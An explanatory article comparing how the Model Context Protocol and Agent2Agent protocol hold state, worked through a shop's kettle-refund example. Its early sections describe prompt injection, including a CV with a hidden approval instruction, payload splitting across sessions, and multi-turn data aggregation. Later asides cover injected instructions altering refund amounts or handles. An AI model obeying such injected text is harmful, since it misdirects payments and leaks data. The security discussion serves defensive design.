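# Tool-use and agent-to-agent protocols for language models: how they hold state and how they are attacked

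## What the two kinds of protocol do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards for connecting language models to other software. MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a database or a calendar. A2A lets one agent hand work to another, often one that a different company runs. An agent is a language model that an application runs in a loop so that it can take several steps towards a goal. Many systems use both protocols. Both must also handle state, which is information from earlier exchanges that affects later ones. Wherever a system keeps state, an attacker may be able to steal it, forge it or write into it.

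For example, a customer might tell an online shop's chat support assistant that a kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund. The assistant looks up the order through an MCP server that the shop runs. Another company handles the shop's payments, so the assistant then uses A2A to ask that company's billing agent for the refund. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives almost the same example, in which a customer service agent passes a difficult billing question to a billing specialist.

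### How a model uses a tool

A language model reads text and produces text. It cannot query a database or move money, so an application has to do those things for it. The loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works* goes like this for the broken kettle:

1. The application sends the model the customer's message along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which fixes what arguments the tool takes. One of them looks up an order by its number.
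2. The model produces a structured request in place of a final answer. The request names the lookup tool and gives the order number as its argument.
3. The application runs the lookup and gets the order record back.
4. The application sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's own tool call and the order record.
5. The model either calls another tool, in which case the loop goes round again, or writes a reply to the customer.

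OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same round trip. The model receives the tool's schema and result, but never its code. It keeps nothing between steps 2 and 4 of this loop, so the application has to send the whole exchange again. The model's context window is the text it reads to produce its next output, and the application decides what goes in it.

The same holds for memory, meaning state that an agent stores and later puts back into a context window. Anthropic publishes a schema for a memory tool, but the developer's application does the storing. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own machines. The model may then read several results before the developer's application receives anything, so the application has no chance to inspect them first.

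MCP standardises how the application discovers tools (step 1) and calls them (step 3), without changing the loop itself. A shop can therefore connect its order database once and use it from any AI application that supports MCP.

### Instructions and data in one window

The customer's complaint, the shop's own instructions and the order record all end up in the same context window. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why this is a problem by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and never runs it as a command.

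A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark a passage as data and train a model to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. The term dates from 2022. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) separates direct injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls third-party content that the model reads. A customer attempts direct injection by typing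 a trick into the shop's chat window, and indirect injection by putting the trick in an order's delivery note and waiting for the assistant to look that order up. Indirect injection is the larger worry for MCP and A2A because both are designed to bring outside text into a context window.

How much damage an injection does depends on which tools the model can use. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to those tools. David C also thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one programmers found for SQL injection. That is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof, but the test results lean the same way. In one experiment that Chhabra and colleagues cite, attackers who adapted their methods to eight different defences got past them about half the time.

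An attacker can split a malicious instruction into harmless-looking fragments, which the model puts together when it summarises or combines its inputs. Chhabra and colleagues call this payload splitting. If the fragments sit in different sections of one CV, this is still a single delivery. The attack becomes multi-turn when they arrive in separate messages, tool calls or sessions (a session is a series of exchanges that a system treats as one connected interaction). For example, if the shop's assistant keeps notes on each customer, half of an instruction could arrive in a delivery note on Monday and the other half in the chat on Friday. A filter that checks each message by itself would pass both.

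Some multi-turn attacks contain no injected instruction. Chhabra and colleagues describe an attacker who asks one agent for the highest salary in a department and a second agent for the name of the person who earns it. Each answer looks innocent, but the attacker can combine them to learn that person's salary. They note that most business software still treats each interaction with an agent as independent. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, a 2026 review of threats to agents in finance, distinguishes threats that act at once, threats that last as long as a session, and threats that carry over into later sessions. The last two kinds are possible only if the system keeps state.

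### Host, client and server in MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in the July 2026 version of MCP. The host is the AI application. It runs the model, holds the conversation, asks the user for consent and decides which tool calls go ahead. For each server it uses, the host creates a client, a component that talks only to that server. The server offers tools, data sources and prompt templates. It may be a small program on the user's own computer or a service run by another company.

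Under the design principles on the same page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or inspect other servers. The order server therefore receives an order number and needs no information about the kettle. This is good design, but its protection is limited. Model Context Protocol documentation leaves the application to manage the context that servers provide, so a carelessly built host can still paste the entire chat into a tool argument. The isolation also ends at the host, because results from separate servers enter the same context window, where text from one server can change what the model requests from another.

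### Client agent and remote agent in A2A

A2A has two roles. The client agent acts for a user, who may be a person or an automated service (A2A Project, *Key Concepts in A2A*). The remote agent receives the work and publishes an Agent Card, a document that describes its skills, address and login requirements. The shop's assistant reads the billing agent's card and sends a message asking for the refund. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows the billing agent to answer with a message straight away or return a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier and a recorded status. The task may continue long after the first reply.

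The client agent gets a card, a task identifier and a series of statuses, but never sees the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026). The billing agent will probably use its own MCP servers to look up the payment and send the money. "Host" and "remote agent" are therefore roles, and one program can play both.

| Party | Role | What it holds | What it cannot see |
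|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant (the shop) | MCP host and A2A client agent | The chat, the tool results and the billing agent's replies | The billing agent's tools, memory and plan |
| Order server (the shop) | MCP server | Order records | The chat, unless the host passes it on |
| Billing agent (another company) | A2A remote agent, and MCP host towards its own servers | The refund task and its own context window | Anything in the chat that the assistant does not send |

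*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts this arrangement as a security benefit, because other agents can reach a tool only through the agent that owns it. The shop's assistant holds no password for the payment system, so an attacker who broke into the assistant could not steal one there. But the assistant can still cause a payment by asking the billing agent for a refund. If an injected instruction has changed the amount in that request, the billing agent may use its valid credentials to pay the wrong sum.

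### How centralised each protocol is

Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) presents A2A as infrastructure for peer-to-peer collaboration. On that view, A2A is decentralised, while MCP is centralised because a single host controls everything.

The labels "tool-use" and "agent-to-agent" describe fairly accurately how the two kinds of protocol handle state and planning. In MCP, one host keeps the conversation history and directs all the servers. In A2A, the shop's assistant and the billing agent each keep their own records and make their own plans, and neither can read the other's.

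Every A2A exchange runs between a client and a server, just as in MCP, so the labels are misleading about the exchange itself. The shop's assistant starts the conversation and the billing agent responds. The billing agent can send later updates on the refund to an address that the shop has registered, but it could delegate work to the shop only if the shop ran an A2A server too. A2A also allows a central coordinator. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on business deployments, describes A2A as peer-oriented but places it under an orchestration layer that checks and synchronises what the agents send each other.

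*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that built the same team of agents twice, once on each protocol. The team turned a written description into a formal software model. One agent drafted the model, a second checked its syntax and a third checked it against the description. A fourth agent ran the process and sent failed drafts back with feedback. This fourth agent was as central in the A2A version as in the MCP version, where each agent was wrapped as a tool on its own MCP server. The developer chose this centralized structure, and both protocols allowed it.

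The protocols differed in how much work they left to the developer. The MCP version took 1,255 lines of code and the A2A version 1,898. Delegating a task from one agent to another took two stages in MCP and six in A2A. But A2A had built-in support for conversations of several turns, including a status that a remote agent could use to request more information, while an MCP server had to keep track of such a conversation itself. The researchers based this last comparison on the specifications because their agents never asked for clarification, and the version of MCP they used predates the July 2026 revision. The line counts come from one team working on one fairly simple task, so they indicate which protocol needs more code but little about how much more.

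The two kinds of protocol differ in how much of a job any one party can see, which matters for security. An MCP host takes part in every call to its servers, so the shop can log and check them all in one place, though this also gives an attacker a single target. Once the refund request goes to the billing company, no one can see the whole job, because the shop can't see which tools the billing agent called and the billing company can't see what the customer wrote. Predoaia and colleagues found no identifier in either protocol that links the records of a whole job across several agents, so developers have to add one themselves.

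Two other protocols, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora, go further towards decentralisation. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Agents using the Agent Network Protocol encrypt their traffic from end to end and authenticate each other with decentralised identifiers, a web standard for names that no central authority has to issue or vouch for. A second layer lets two agents negotiate which communication standard to use. Agents using Agora agree on a message format among themselves and write it down in a protocol document, which other agents can reuse even if they have never had contact with the agents that wrote it. Agora is meant to ease a three-way trade-off between handling many kinds of message, keeping costs low and needing little human effort to set up. There is little security research on either protocol.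 According to Anbiaee and colleagues, the work on Agora is based on the assumption that all agents cooperate, and nobody has yet tested either protocol properly against attackers.

### History and governance

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, according to *A2A vs MCP*, a comparison on an unofficial MCP blog. Its first specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) defined a "stateful session protocol". Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in August 2025, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

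A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. Its additions include signed Agent Cards, which let a client agent check cryptographically who issued a card. A month later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the number of supporting organisations above 150, up from about 50 at launch. Support can mean little more than being listed as a supporter, but some organisations do use the protocol. Huawei, for example, has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps.

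MCP changed more drastically on 28 July 2026, when its maintainers published a revision that removed sessions from the protocol. Every request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. The announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), says developers wanted this for reliability and scale, and that the main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. On 17 August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* reports that the Agentic AI Foundation launched in December 2025 with fewer than 40 members and now has more than 250.

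Both protocols change so fast that a claim about either one means little without a version number. Ghumare warns that almost every A2A guide from 2025, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong about the details of the message fields. Old versions also remain in use. An A2A server treats a request that states no version as version 0.3, and Model Context Protocol maintainers promise to keep a feature for at least twelve months after marking it as outdated. So an attack demonstrated on a 2025 version may still work against a system in use today, or it may fail because the field it relied on no longer exists.

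## How the Model Context Protocol carries state between calls

Before the revision of 28 July 2026, an MCP server could open a session with a client and keep information about that client until the session ended. The revision removed sessions from the protocol. Applications still need to keep track of shopping baskets, half-finished forms and jobs that run for ten minutes, so they now have to carry that state in other ways. Tracing the order lookup for the broken kettle before and after the revision shows what changed.

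### The order lookup with a session

Under the revision of 25 November 2025, a client that reaches the order server over the web has to complete a handshake before it can call a tool:

1. The client sends an `initialize` request with the protocol version, its own name and its capabilities, which are the optional features it supports.
2. The server replies with its version and capabilities. It can also put an `Mcp-Session-Id` in the reply's headers, the labelled lines that come before the body of a web message.
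3. The client confirms with a short `initialized` notification.
4. The client calls the lookup tool with the order number and repeats the session ID in a header. It does the same on every later request until the session ends.

Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the handshake was mandatory but the session ID was optional. A server that issued a session ID could use it to look up everything it had stored about the client. For example, the tool call in step 4 didn't repeat the client's capabilities, so the server had to store them from step 1.

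*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, lists five things that servers tied to a session: the agreed version and capabilities, questions still waiting for the user's answer, application data such as a shopping basket, tool lists that changed during the session, and subscriptions to updates.

### Why sessions were hard to run

A busy shop runs several copies of its order server behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them. The session sits in the memory of whichever copy answered `initialize`. With two copies taking turns, each later request has a one-in-two chance of reaching the right one, according to Madabhushi (2026), in *MCP sessions are gone. Where should your state live?*

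Operators could work around this with sticky routing, in which the load balancer sends all of a session's requests to the same copy, or with a shared session store that every copy could read. Hefner and Roth (2025), in *Make MCP Stateless*, object that sticky routing can load some copies more heavily than others, and that a crash still destroys the sessions on the failed copy. A shared store avoids both problems but is another system to run. Alexander notes that MCP's own TypeScript software kit also made a shared store difficult to use, because the kit had no public way to rebuild a session on another machine.

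Restarting a server could also disrupt its sessions. A server that no longer recognised a session was supposed to return a 404 error, and the client was supposed to start a new session. A client that did so could lose any data the server had attached to the old session. Madabhushi cites reports of clients that failed instead of starting a new session. FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, could return a different error after a restart, which didn't signal that the client should start a new session.

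Better infrastructure could have fixed most of that, but not Alexander's main complaint, that nobody could say what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop applications opened one at launch, and web clients usually opened one per page load. If the order server kept a half-finished return form in the session, the form would be gone before ChatGPT's next call, while in most desktop applications every open chat would share it.

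The Agentic AI Foundation describes how two conversations can share state through one server, so that instructions from one influence the other. A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, first ran its MCP server without sessions and found this worked well. The team later added session IDs only to track which clients were making which calls.

### The same lookup in one request

Under the July 2026 revision, the client can send the tool call straight away. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) sets out the fields. For the kettle, with a tool named `lookup_order`, they would be:

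| Part of the request | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Header | `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `2026-07-28` |
| Header | `Mcp-Method` | `tools/call` |
| Header | `Mcp-Name` | `lookup_order` |
| Body | `method` | `tools/call` |
| Body | `name` and `arguments` | `lookup_order` and the order number |
| Body, under `_meta` | `io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion` | `2026-07-28` |
| Body, under `_meta` | `io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities` | The optional features the client supports, or an empty object |
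| Body, under `_meta` | `io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo` | The assistant's name and version |

The `_meta` part of the body holds information about the request itself. It must include the version and capabilities. The final specification only recommends including `clientInfo`, although Hefner and Roth had proposed requiring it.

The three headers repeat information from the body so that a load balancer or security gateway can identify the requested tool without opening the body. But a gateway could act on a harmless tool name in the header while the server runs a different tool named in the body, so the server must compare the two and reject any mismatch with error code -32020. If the server doesn't support the version in the request, it returns error -32022 with a list of the versions it does support, and the client retries with one of those. Otherwise, it runs the lookup and returns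 the order record in a result marked `complete`.

Guides based on the May 2026 release candidate may give values that differ from the final text. For example, the Model Context Protocol post announcing the release candidate used `inputRequired` for one result type, which is `input_required` in the final text. Earlier drafts also numbered the header error -32001.

A client can call `server/discover` to learn a server's versions and capabilities in advance. The call is optional for clients, but every server has to support it. A server that supports only the new revision should ignore any `Mcp-Session-Id` that an old client sends.

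Under the 2025 revision, a client that lost its connection halfway through a reply could reconnect and pick up the missing part. Under the new design, the reply is lost and the client has to send the request again with a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Repeating an order lookup does no harm, but a tool that sends money needs its own safeguard against paying twice, since the server may have acted on the first request before the connection broke.

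Predoaia and colleagues found that no identifier links the records of a whole job. The July revision is relevant to this gap because it sets fixed names for the `_meta` fields that carry a trace identifier, following an existing web standard. If every component along the way passes the identifier on, the shop can follow one tool call from the assistant through the order server to whatever the server calls next.

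### What "stateless" means here

Hefner and Roth use "stateless" in its usual networking sense, meaning that the server keeps no session state from earlier requests. Each request either contains what the server needs or refers to state stored elsewhere. HTTP is stateless in this sense, and online shops have run on it for decades. Hefner and Roth concede that MCP is not completely stateless, because some replies are streams that stay open and carry many messages.

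The rule covers local servers too. A server on the user's own computer usually exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output (stdio). Its process stays alive between calls, so developers can easily mistake it for a conversation. Draft Model Context Protocol documentation forbids servers to treat it as one, because a client may send unrelated requests over the same connection. Alexander accepts that a local server that keeps a single browser in memory will still run, but advises its developer to change it. The host decides whether a process lasts for one chat or a whole day, and the server cannot detect which.

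Some working systems still use sessions. The maintainers removed them from the protocol without the twelve months' notice that they now promise for other features, so a server that depends on sessions has to stay on an older revision until its developers rewrite it. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls the revisions up to November 2025 "legacy" and those from July 2026 "modern". A client that supports only one kind can't use a server that supports only the other. Over the web, a client that supports both tries a modern request first and falls back to the old handshake if it gets an error that isn't a modern one. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support for the July revision as still rolling out across the company's products on release day.

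With one setting, the current TypeScript SDK answers requests from old clients but doesn't recreate their sessions, as Madabhushi warns. Whether a server still has session IDs that an attacker could steal therefore depends on its settings as well as its version.

### State handles

Returning the kettle takes several calls. The assistant has to open a return, attach the customer's photo and submit the form. Without a session, the order server can connect these calls by issuing a state handle:

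1. The model calls `create_return` with the order number.
2. The server saves an empty return in its database and sends back an identifier, say `ret_7k2p`.
3. The host puts this result into the context window, so the model can read the identifier.
4. The model calls `add_photo` and gives `ret_7k2p` as one of the arguments.
5. The server checks that the caller may use this return, finds it in the database and adds the photo.

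MCP has no special field for handles. The handle `ret_7k2p` is a string in a tool result and later a string in a tool argument, just like an order number. Alexander argues that developers already know this pattern well. When a model creates a pull request (a proposed change to code), GitHub's MCP server returns a number, which the model then passes to the tools that update or merge the pull request. The official servers of Stripe, Notion and Linear work the same way.

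Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives non-binding advice on designing handles. A handle should be opaque, meaning that nobody can read its contents or guess the next handle from its form. The description of the tool that creates the handle should state how long the stored data will last, because the model reads that description when deciding whether to create one. A call with an expired handle should return an error saying that the handle has expired, so that the model can create a new handle. The server should also check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, since otherwise anyone could use a stolen or guessed one.

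Developers kept some information in sessions that never needed to be stored. Madabhushi gives the example of a server with one tool that selects an environment, such as production or staging, and another that reads the last hundred lines of its log. The log tool's result depends on a choice that isn't included in the call. If two calls select different environments, the later selection replaces the earlier one, and the log tool can return the wrong log. This can happen even with a single copy of the server, where routing isn't involved. It is simpler to make the environment an argument of the log tool.

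### Questions in the middle of a call

Sometimes a server needs something from the user before it can finish. Suppose the model calls `submit_return` and the shop wants the customer to choose between a refund and a replacement. Under the 2025 revision, the server would send its own request to the client over a connection that stayed open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* describes the replacement:

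1. The client sends the `submit_return` call with the return's identifier.
2. The server replies with a result of type `input_required`. Under `inputRequests` it puts a form with the two options. It can also include `requestState`, a string that contains whatever it needs in order to continue.
3. The host shows the form, and the customer picks a refund.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new request number. It adds the customer's answer under `inputResponses` and an exact copy of `requestState`.
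5. Any copy of the server can read the string, finish the job and return a result of type `complete`.

The server doesn't have to store anything between steps 2 and 4, because the client holds the state. If the customer closes the chat at step 3, no process on the server is left waiting. The server can also repeat the loop, for instance if the customer leaves part of the form blank.

A state handle is a name for data in the server's database, whereas `requestState` can contain the data itself. The client also returns `requestState` automatically, so the model never has to copy it. The specification forbids the client to read or change the string, but it can't prevent this. The sample string on the Model Context Protocol page about tools is in Base64, which anyone can decode, and it contains the location "New York". Servers must therefore treat every returned `requestState` as text that an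 attacker may have altered.

A server can request three things this way: an answer from the user (elicitation), text from the host's model (sampling), and a list of the folders it may work in (roots). Sampling can also carry injected instructions. The July revision deprecates sampling and roots, though both still work. A server may make these requests only while handling a client request, so each of its requests traces back to something the user or agent started.

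This change makes it practical for servers that already ran without sessions to ask users questions. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that the company's server couldn't easily do this before. The server can now ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data.

### Jobs that outlast one request

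Suppose the shop's manager asks the assistant for a report on every kettle customers returned this year, and the server needs ten minutes to write it. Holding a connection open that long is risky, especially now that a client can't resume a broken reply. Hefner and Roth say that jobs that must survive a lost connection should use tasks.

Tasks are an optional extension to the core protocol. The client lists the extension among its capabilities on each request. If the server runs the report as a task, it answers the tool call with a task handle instead of the report. The client then checks progress with `tasks/get`, sends any further input with `tasks/update`, and can stop the job with `tasks/cancel`. If only one side supports the extension, that side must fall back on ordinary calls or reject the request.

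The November 2025 revision had an experimental version of tasks in the core protocol, including a `tasks/list` method that let a client list its tasks. The maintainers dropped that method because without sessions "it can't be scoped safely", according to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate. A server that can't tell which tasks belong to whom might show one customer's tasks to another. A client now has to keep the handle of every task it starts.

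### Subscriptions and cached tool lists

A host learns which tools a server offers by calling `tools/list`, and the reply now states how long the list stays valid. The field `ttlMs` gives this time in milliseconds. The sample on the Model Context Protocol's tools page uses 300,000, or five minutes. The field `cacheScope` is "private" if the cached list belongs to one set of credentials and "public" if different users may share it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, in the PHP SDK manual, warns that "public" lets a shared proxy give one caller's answer to another. Developers should therefore use it only for lists that are the same for everyone. The Python SDK defaults to zero milliseconds and "private", according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so nothing counts as fresh until a developer sets a longer time.

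Caching became safe because the revision also stops a list from varying with the connection or earlier calls, though it may vary with the caller's credentials. Previously, a database server could hide its query tool until the model had called a tool to connect. Now the server has to list both tools from the start, and the query tool takes the database connection's handle as an argument.

The saving matters most for a host that starts many subagents, or helper agents with narrower jobs. When lists could differ between sessions, each subagent had to fetch the list from every server. Alexander calculates that ten subagents using five servers needed fifty fetches, but need only five with caching.

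A cached list can go out of date before it expires. To receive changes sooner, a client sends a `subscriptions/listen` request that names the kinds of notice it should get, and the server keeps the reply open as a stream. The first message confirms which notices the server will send. Each notice carries the ID of the original request, so a client with several subscriptions can tell them apart. If the stream breaks, the client has to open a new one and fetch the lists again, because the server doesn't replay missed notices, according to the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation.

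Subscriptions also complicate the claim that any copy of a server can handle any request, because one copy holds the stream open while the tool list may change on another. The Model Context Protocol manual for the PHP kit therefore tells developers to set up a notification bus, a channel the copies use to notify each other of changes. The shop no longer needs a shared session store, but it still needs this shared channel if it offers subscriptions.

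The five ways of carrying state put it in different places:

| Carrier | Where the state is | What the client sends later |
|---|---|---|
| State handle | The server's storage | The handle, which the model supplies as a tool argument |
| Multi round-trip request | Usually the `requestState` string, which the client holds | An exact copy of the string and the user's answers |
| Task | The server's record of the job | The task handle |
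| Subscription | An open stream on one copy of the server | Nothing while it is open, and a new request if it breaks |
| Cached tool list | The client or a proxy | Nothing until `ttlMs` runs out |

### What the host keeps

None of these carriers holds the conversation or the assistant's long-term notes on each customer, so the host is still responsible for both. Some MCP servers offer tools for saving and finding notes, but the protocol treats those notes like any other tool result.

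Removing sessions therefore does not stop an instruction planted in those notes from reaching the model days later, whichever revision the order server uses.

The model now reads its handles from the conversation history. If the customer reopens the chat the next day, `ret_7k2p` is still in the transcript and the model can continue the return. Under the old design, the client would have had to save the session ID separately, and Alexander found that almost no clients did.

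But a host can also lose a handle. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many hosts replace the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out `ret_7k2p`, the return is still in the shop's database but the model no longer has the handle it needs to reach it. Alexander suggests that servers offer a tool for listing open items so the model can find them again. The protocol doesn't mark strings as handles, which makes it harder for a host to identify what a summary must preserve. Alexander leaves this problem to a future proposal.

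### The case for visible handles and what they cost

The maintainers give two main reasons for preferring handles to sessions. The first is that handles make the server easier to scale. Any copy of the server can take a request, so the shop can add copies without sticky routing. This helps, but every copy must still be able to reach the data behind a handle. The shop has replaced a session store with an ordinary database, which it probably already had.

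The second reason is that the model can see a handle and reason about it. Alexander imagines an agent that sends several subagents to research products. The subagents should all add to the same basket, but each needs its own browser. A shared session would make them share one browser, and separate sessions would give them separate baskets. With handles, the agent creates one basket and passes its identifier to every subagent, and each subagent opens its own browser.

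People can also see a handle. Madabhushi compares two versions of a checkout tool. The session version takes no arguments, so a person who has to approve the purchase can't tell from the call which basket it will pay for. The handle version identifies the basket in both the approval prompt and the log.

The evidence that models manage handles well comes mostly from experience. The Model Context Protocol release announcement reports that handles worked better than hidden session state, but gives no measurements. Alexander points out that models already copy file paths, web addresses and pull request numbers from one call to the next, and says that current models do so reliably. This is believable because many popular servers depend on it, but a comparison of error rates on long tasks would be more convincing.

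There is better evidence on how much the change would break. Alexander reports an automated survey of a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified the code:

| Use of the session ID | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Standard code from the TypeScript kit that matches requests to connections | 3.5% |
| A setting that the server never reads | 2.8% |
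| Storing application data | 2.5% |
| Sticky routing in a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Tying login data to the session | 0.5% |

On these figures, fewer than 4% of servers used session IDs in a way that required a redesign. But the sample gives a hobby project the same weight as a server with a million users, and it excludes private code. Large companies are the most likely to run gateways with sticky routing, so the survey may understate the disruption for them.

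The main drawback of handles is that they sit in the model's context window, whereas session IDs travelled in a header that the model never saw. A handle can spread from the context window to chat logs, subagent instructions and whatever a user copies and pastes. The model can also pick the wrong handle, by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Madabhushi recommends giving each basket a readable name, such as "Birthday gifts", and repeating it in every result so that a mistake is visible before the customer pays.

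In theory, a server could once delete the basket when the session ended. Now the server has to set an expiry time, because a model may never call the tool that deletes the basket. Alexander replies that servers relied on expiry times anyway, because clients ended their sessions at moments that had little to do with the conversation. But each developer must now choose and enforce a lifetime and check who is calling. If the developer forgets that check, the server will expose a customer's return to anyone who has its identifier.

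## How Agent2Agent carries state between agents

In A2A, the shop's assistant and the billing agent each keep their own record of the work. Two identifiers connect these records: a `taskId` for the refund and a `contextId` for the wider conversation. The rules below come from A2A 1.0.

### The refund, step by step

Suppose the customer wants £30 back for the broken kettle. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange could go like this:

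1. The assistant fetches the billing agent's Agent Card from a fixed path on the billing company's site, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, the protocol version at each one and the accepted login methods.
2. The shop obtains a credential, such as an access token, outside A2A. The assistant attaches it to every request, along with a header that gives the protocol version.
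3. The assistant calls `SendMessage` with a request to refund £30 for the order. It makes up a `messageId` but leaves out `contextId` and `taskId`, because this is the first contact.
4. The billing agent creates a task and finds that the customer's payment card has expired. It returns the task with a `taskId`, a `contextId`, the status input-required and a question about where to send the money.
5. The assistant asks the customer, then sends the answer in a second message with the same `taskId`.
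6. The billing agent makes the payment, marks the task as completed and attaches a receipt. A2A calls such an output an artifact.

Every message the client sends has the role `ROLE_USER`, whether a customer typed it or the assistant's model wrote it, so the billing agent can't use this field to tell the two apart.

By default, the call in step 3 stays open until the task finishes or needs something from outside. The client can set `returnImmediately` to get the task back as soon as it exists. Ghumare considers the default sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job, because a gateway may time out before the job finishes.

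If the connection breaks before any reply arrives, sending the request again risks a second refund, as it does with an MCP tool. The billing agent may use the `messageId` to detect a duplicate, but A2A doesn't require it to. The assistant can reduce the risk by listing its recent tasks before trying again.

The billing agent could also have replied without creating a task. A2A Protocol's guide *Life of a Task* recommends a direct message for simple exchanges and a task for work that someone needs to track. Some agents send only messages, while others return even a trivial answer as a completed task. An agent can also use both, so the billing agent might answer a question about expired cards with a message and create a task only when the assistant asks for the money.

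The receipt comes as an artifact because messages aren't a reliable way to deliver results in A2A. A client that loses its connection may miss some messages, and the agent doesn't have to keep them.

### Task states

A task has one of nine states. One of them, unspecified, is a placeholder for an unknown state. The other eight fall into three groups:

| State | Group | Meaning for the refund |
|---|---|---|
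| Submitted | Active | The billing agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | Active | The billing agent is arranging the payment |
| Input-required | Interrupted | The billing agent needs more information, such as an account number |
| Auth-required | Interrupted | The billing agent needs a credential or someone's approval |
| Completed | Terminal | The billing agent has made the refund |
| Failed | Terminal | The work ended in an error |
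| Canceled | Terminal | The work stopped before it was finished |
| Rejected | Terminal | The billing agent declined to do the work |

A simple refund goes from submitted to working to completed. A working task can move to an interrupted state and back as often as the agent needs. An agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it finds that it can't or won't continue. The client can ask to cancel any unfinished task, but the work may already have gone too far to stop.

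A task that reaches a terminal state cannot leave it. If the assistant sends another message to the completed refund task, the billing agent must return `UnsupportedOperationError`. An attempt to cancel the task produces `TaskNotCancelableError`.

When a task is interrupted as input-required, the assistant sends the missing information in an ordinary message. The auth-required state is for tasks that need permission. Suppose the billing company wants the shop manager's approval for any refund above £25. The billing agent moves the task to auth-required and explains what it needs. The assistant can then contact the manager, or reply to correct or refuse the request.

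The approval should normally go straight to the billing company over a separate secure channel, because if it travelled through a chain of agents, each of them could read it. The billing agent may resume work as soon as the approval arrives, without another message from the assistant, so the assistant may miss the result unless it keeps watching the task. Ghumare adds that moving a task to auth-required doesn't authorise anything by itself, and that the agent must not assume a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task.

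### Who creates the identifiers

The server always creates the `taskId`. If a client sends an ID that matches no existing task, the agent must return `TaskNotFoundError`.

The `contextId` usually comes from the server too. When a message arrives without one, the agent may generate one and, if it does, must include it in the reply. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data definitions, requires a `contextId` on every message from the server.

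A client may propose its own `contextId`, but should do so only if its developer knows how the agent will handle it. The agent can accept the proposed value or reject the request with an error, but it must not generate a different one for the reply, which would leave the client and agent with different IDs for the same conversation.

After the first exchange, the combination of IDs in a message determines what happens to it:

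| IDs in the message | What the billing agent does |
|---|---|
| Neither | Treats it as the start of a new conversation |
| `contextId` only | Replies, or starts a new task, within the existing conversation |
| `taskId` only | Continues that task and works out the `contextId` from it |
| Both, and they match | Continues that task |
| Both, but the task belongs to another context | Must reject the message |

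A2A doesn't define a named error for mismatched IDs, so client developers can't count on a particular code. A matching pair shows only that the two IDs belong together, so the agent must still check on every request that the caller is allowed to use them.

### A new task in an old conversation

Two days later, the customer asks for the postage back as well. The first refund task can't restart, so the assistant sends a new message with the old `contextId` and no `taskId`, and the billing agent creates a second task. The new task can inherit context from the first, so the assistant may not need to repeat the order number or explain the expired card again. The A2A specification encourages agents to use this shared context but lets them decide what carries over. An agent might give its model the entire earlier exchange or only a summary.

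The assistant can also put the first task's ID in the `referenceTaskIds` field to show the billing agent which earlier work the message is about. This helps when one conversation contains several tasks. In an example from the A2A Protocol guide, a client books a flight to Helsinki and then starts two tasks that depend on that booking, one for a hotel and one for a snowmobile trip.

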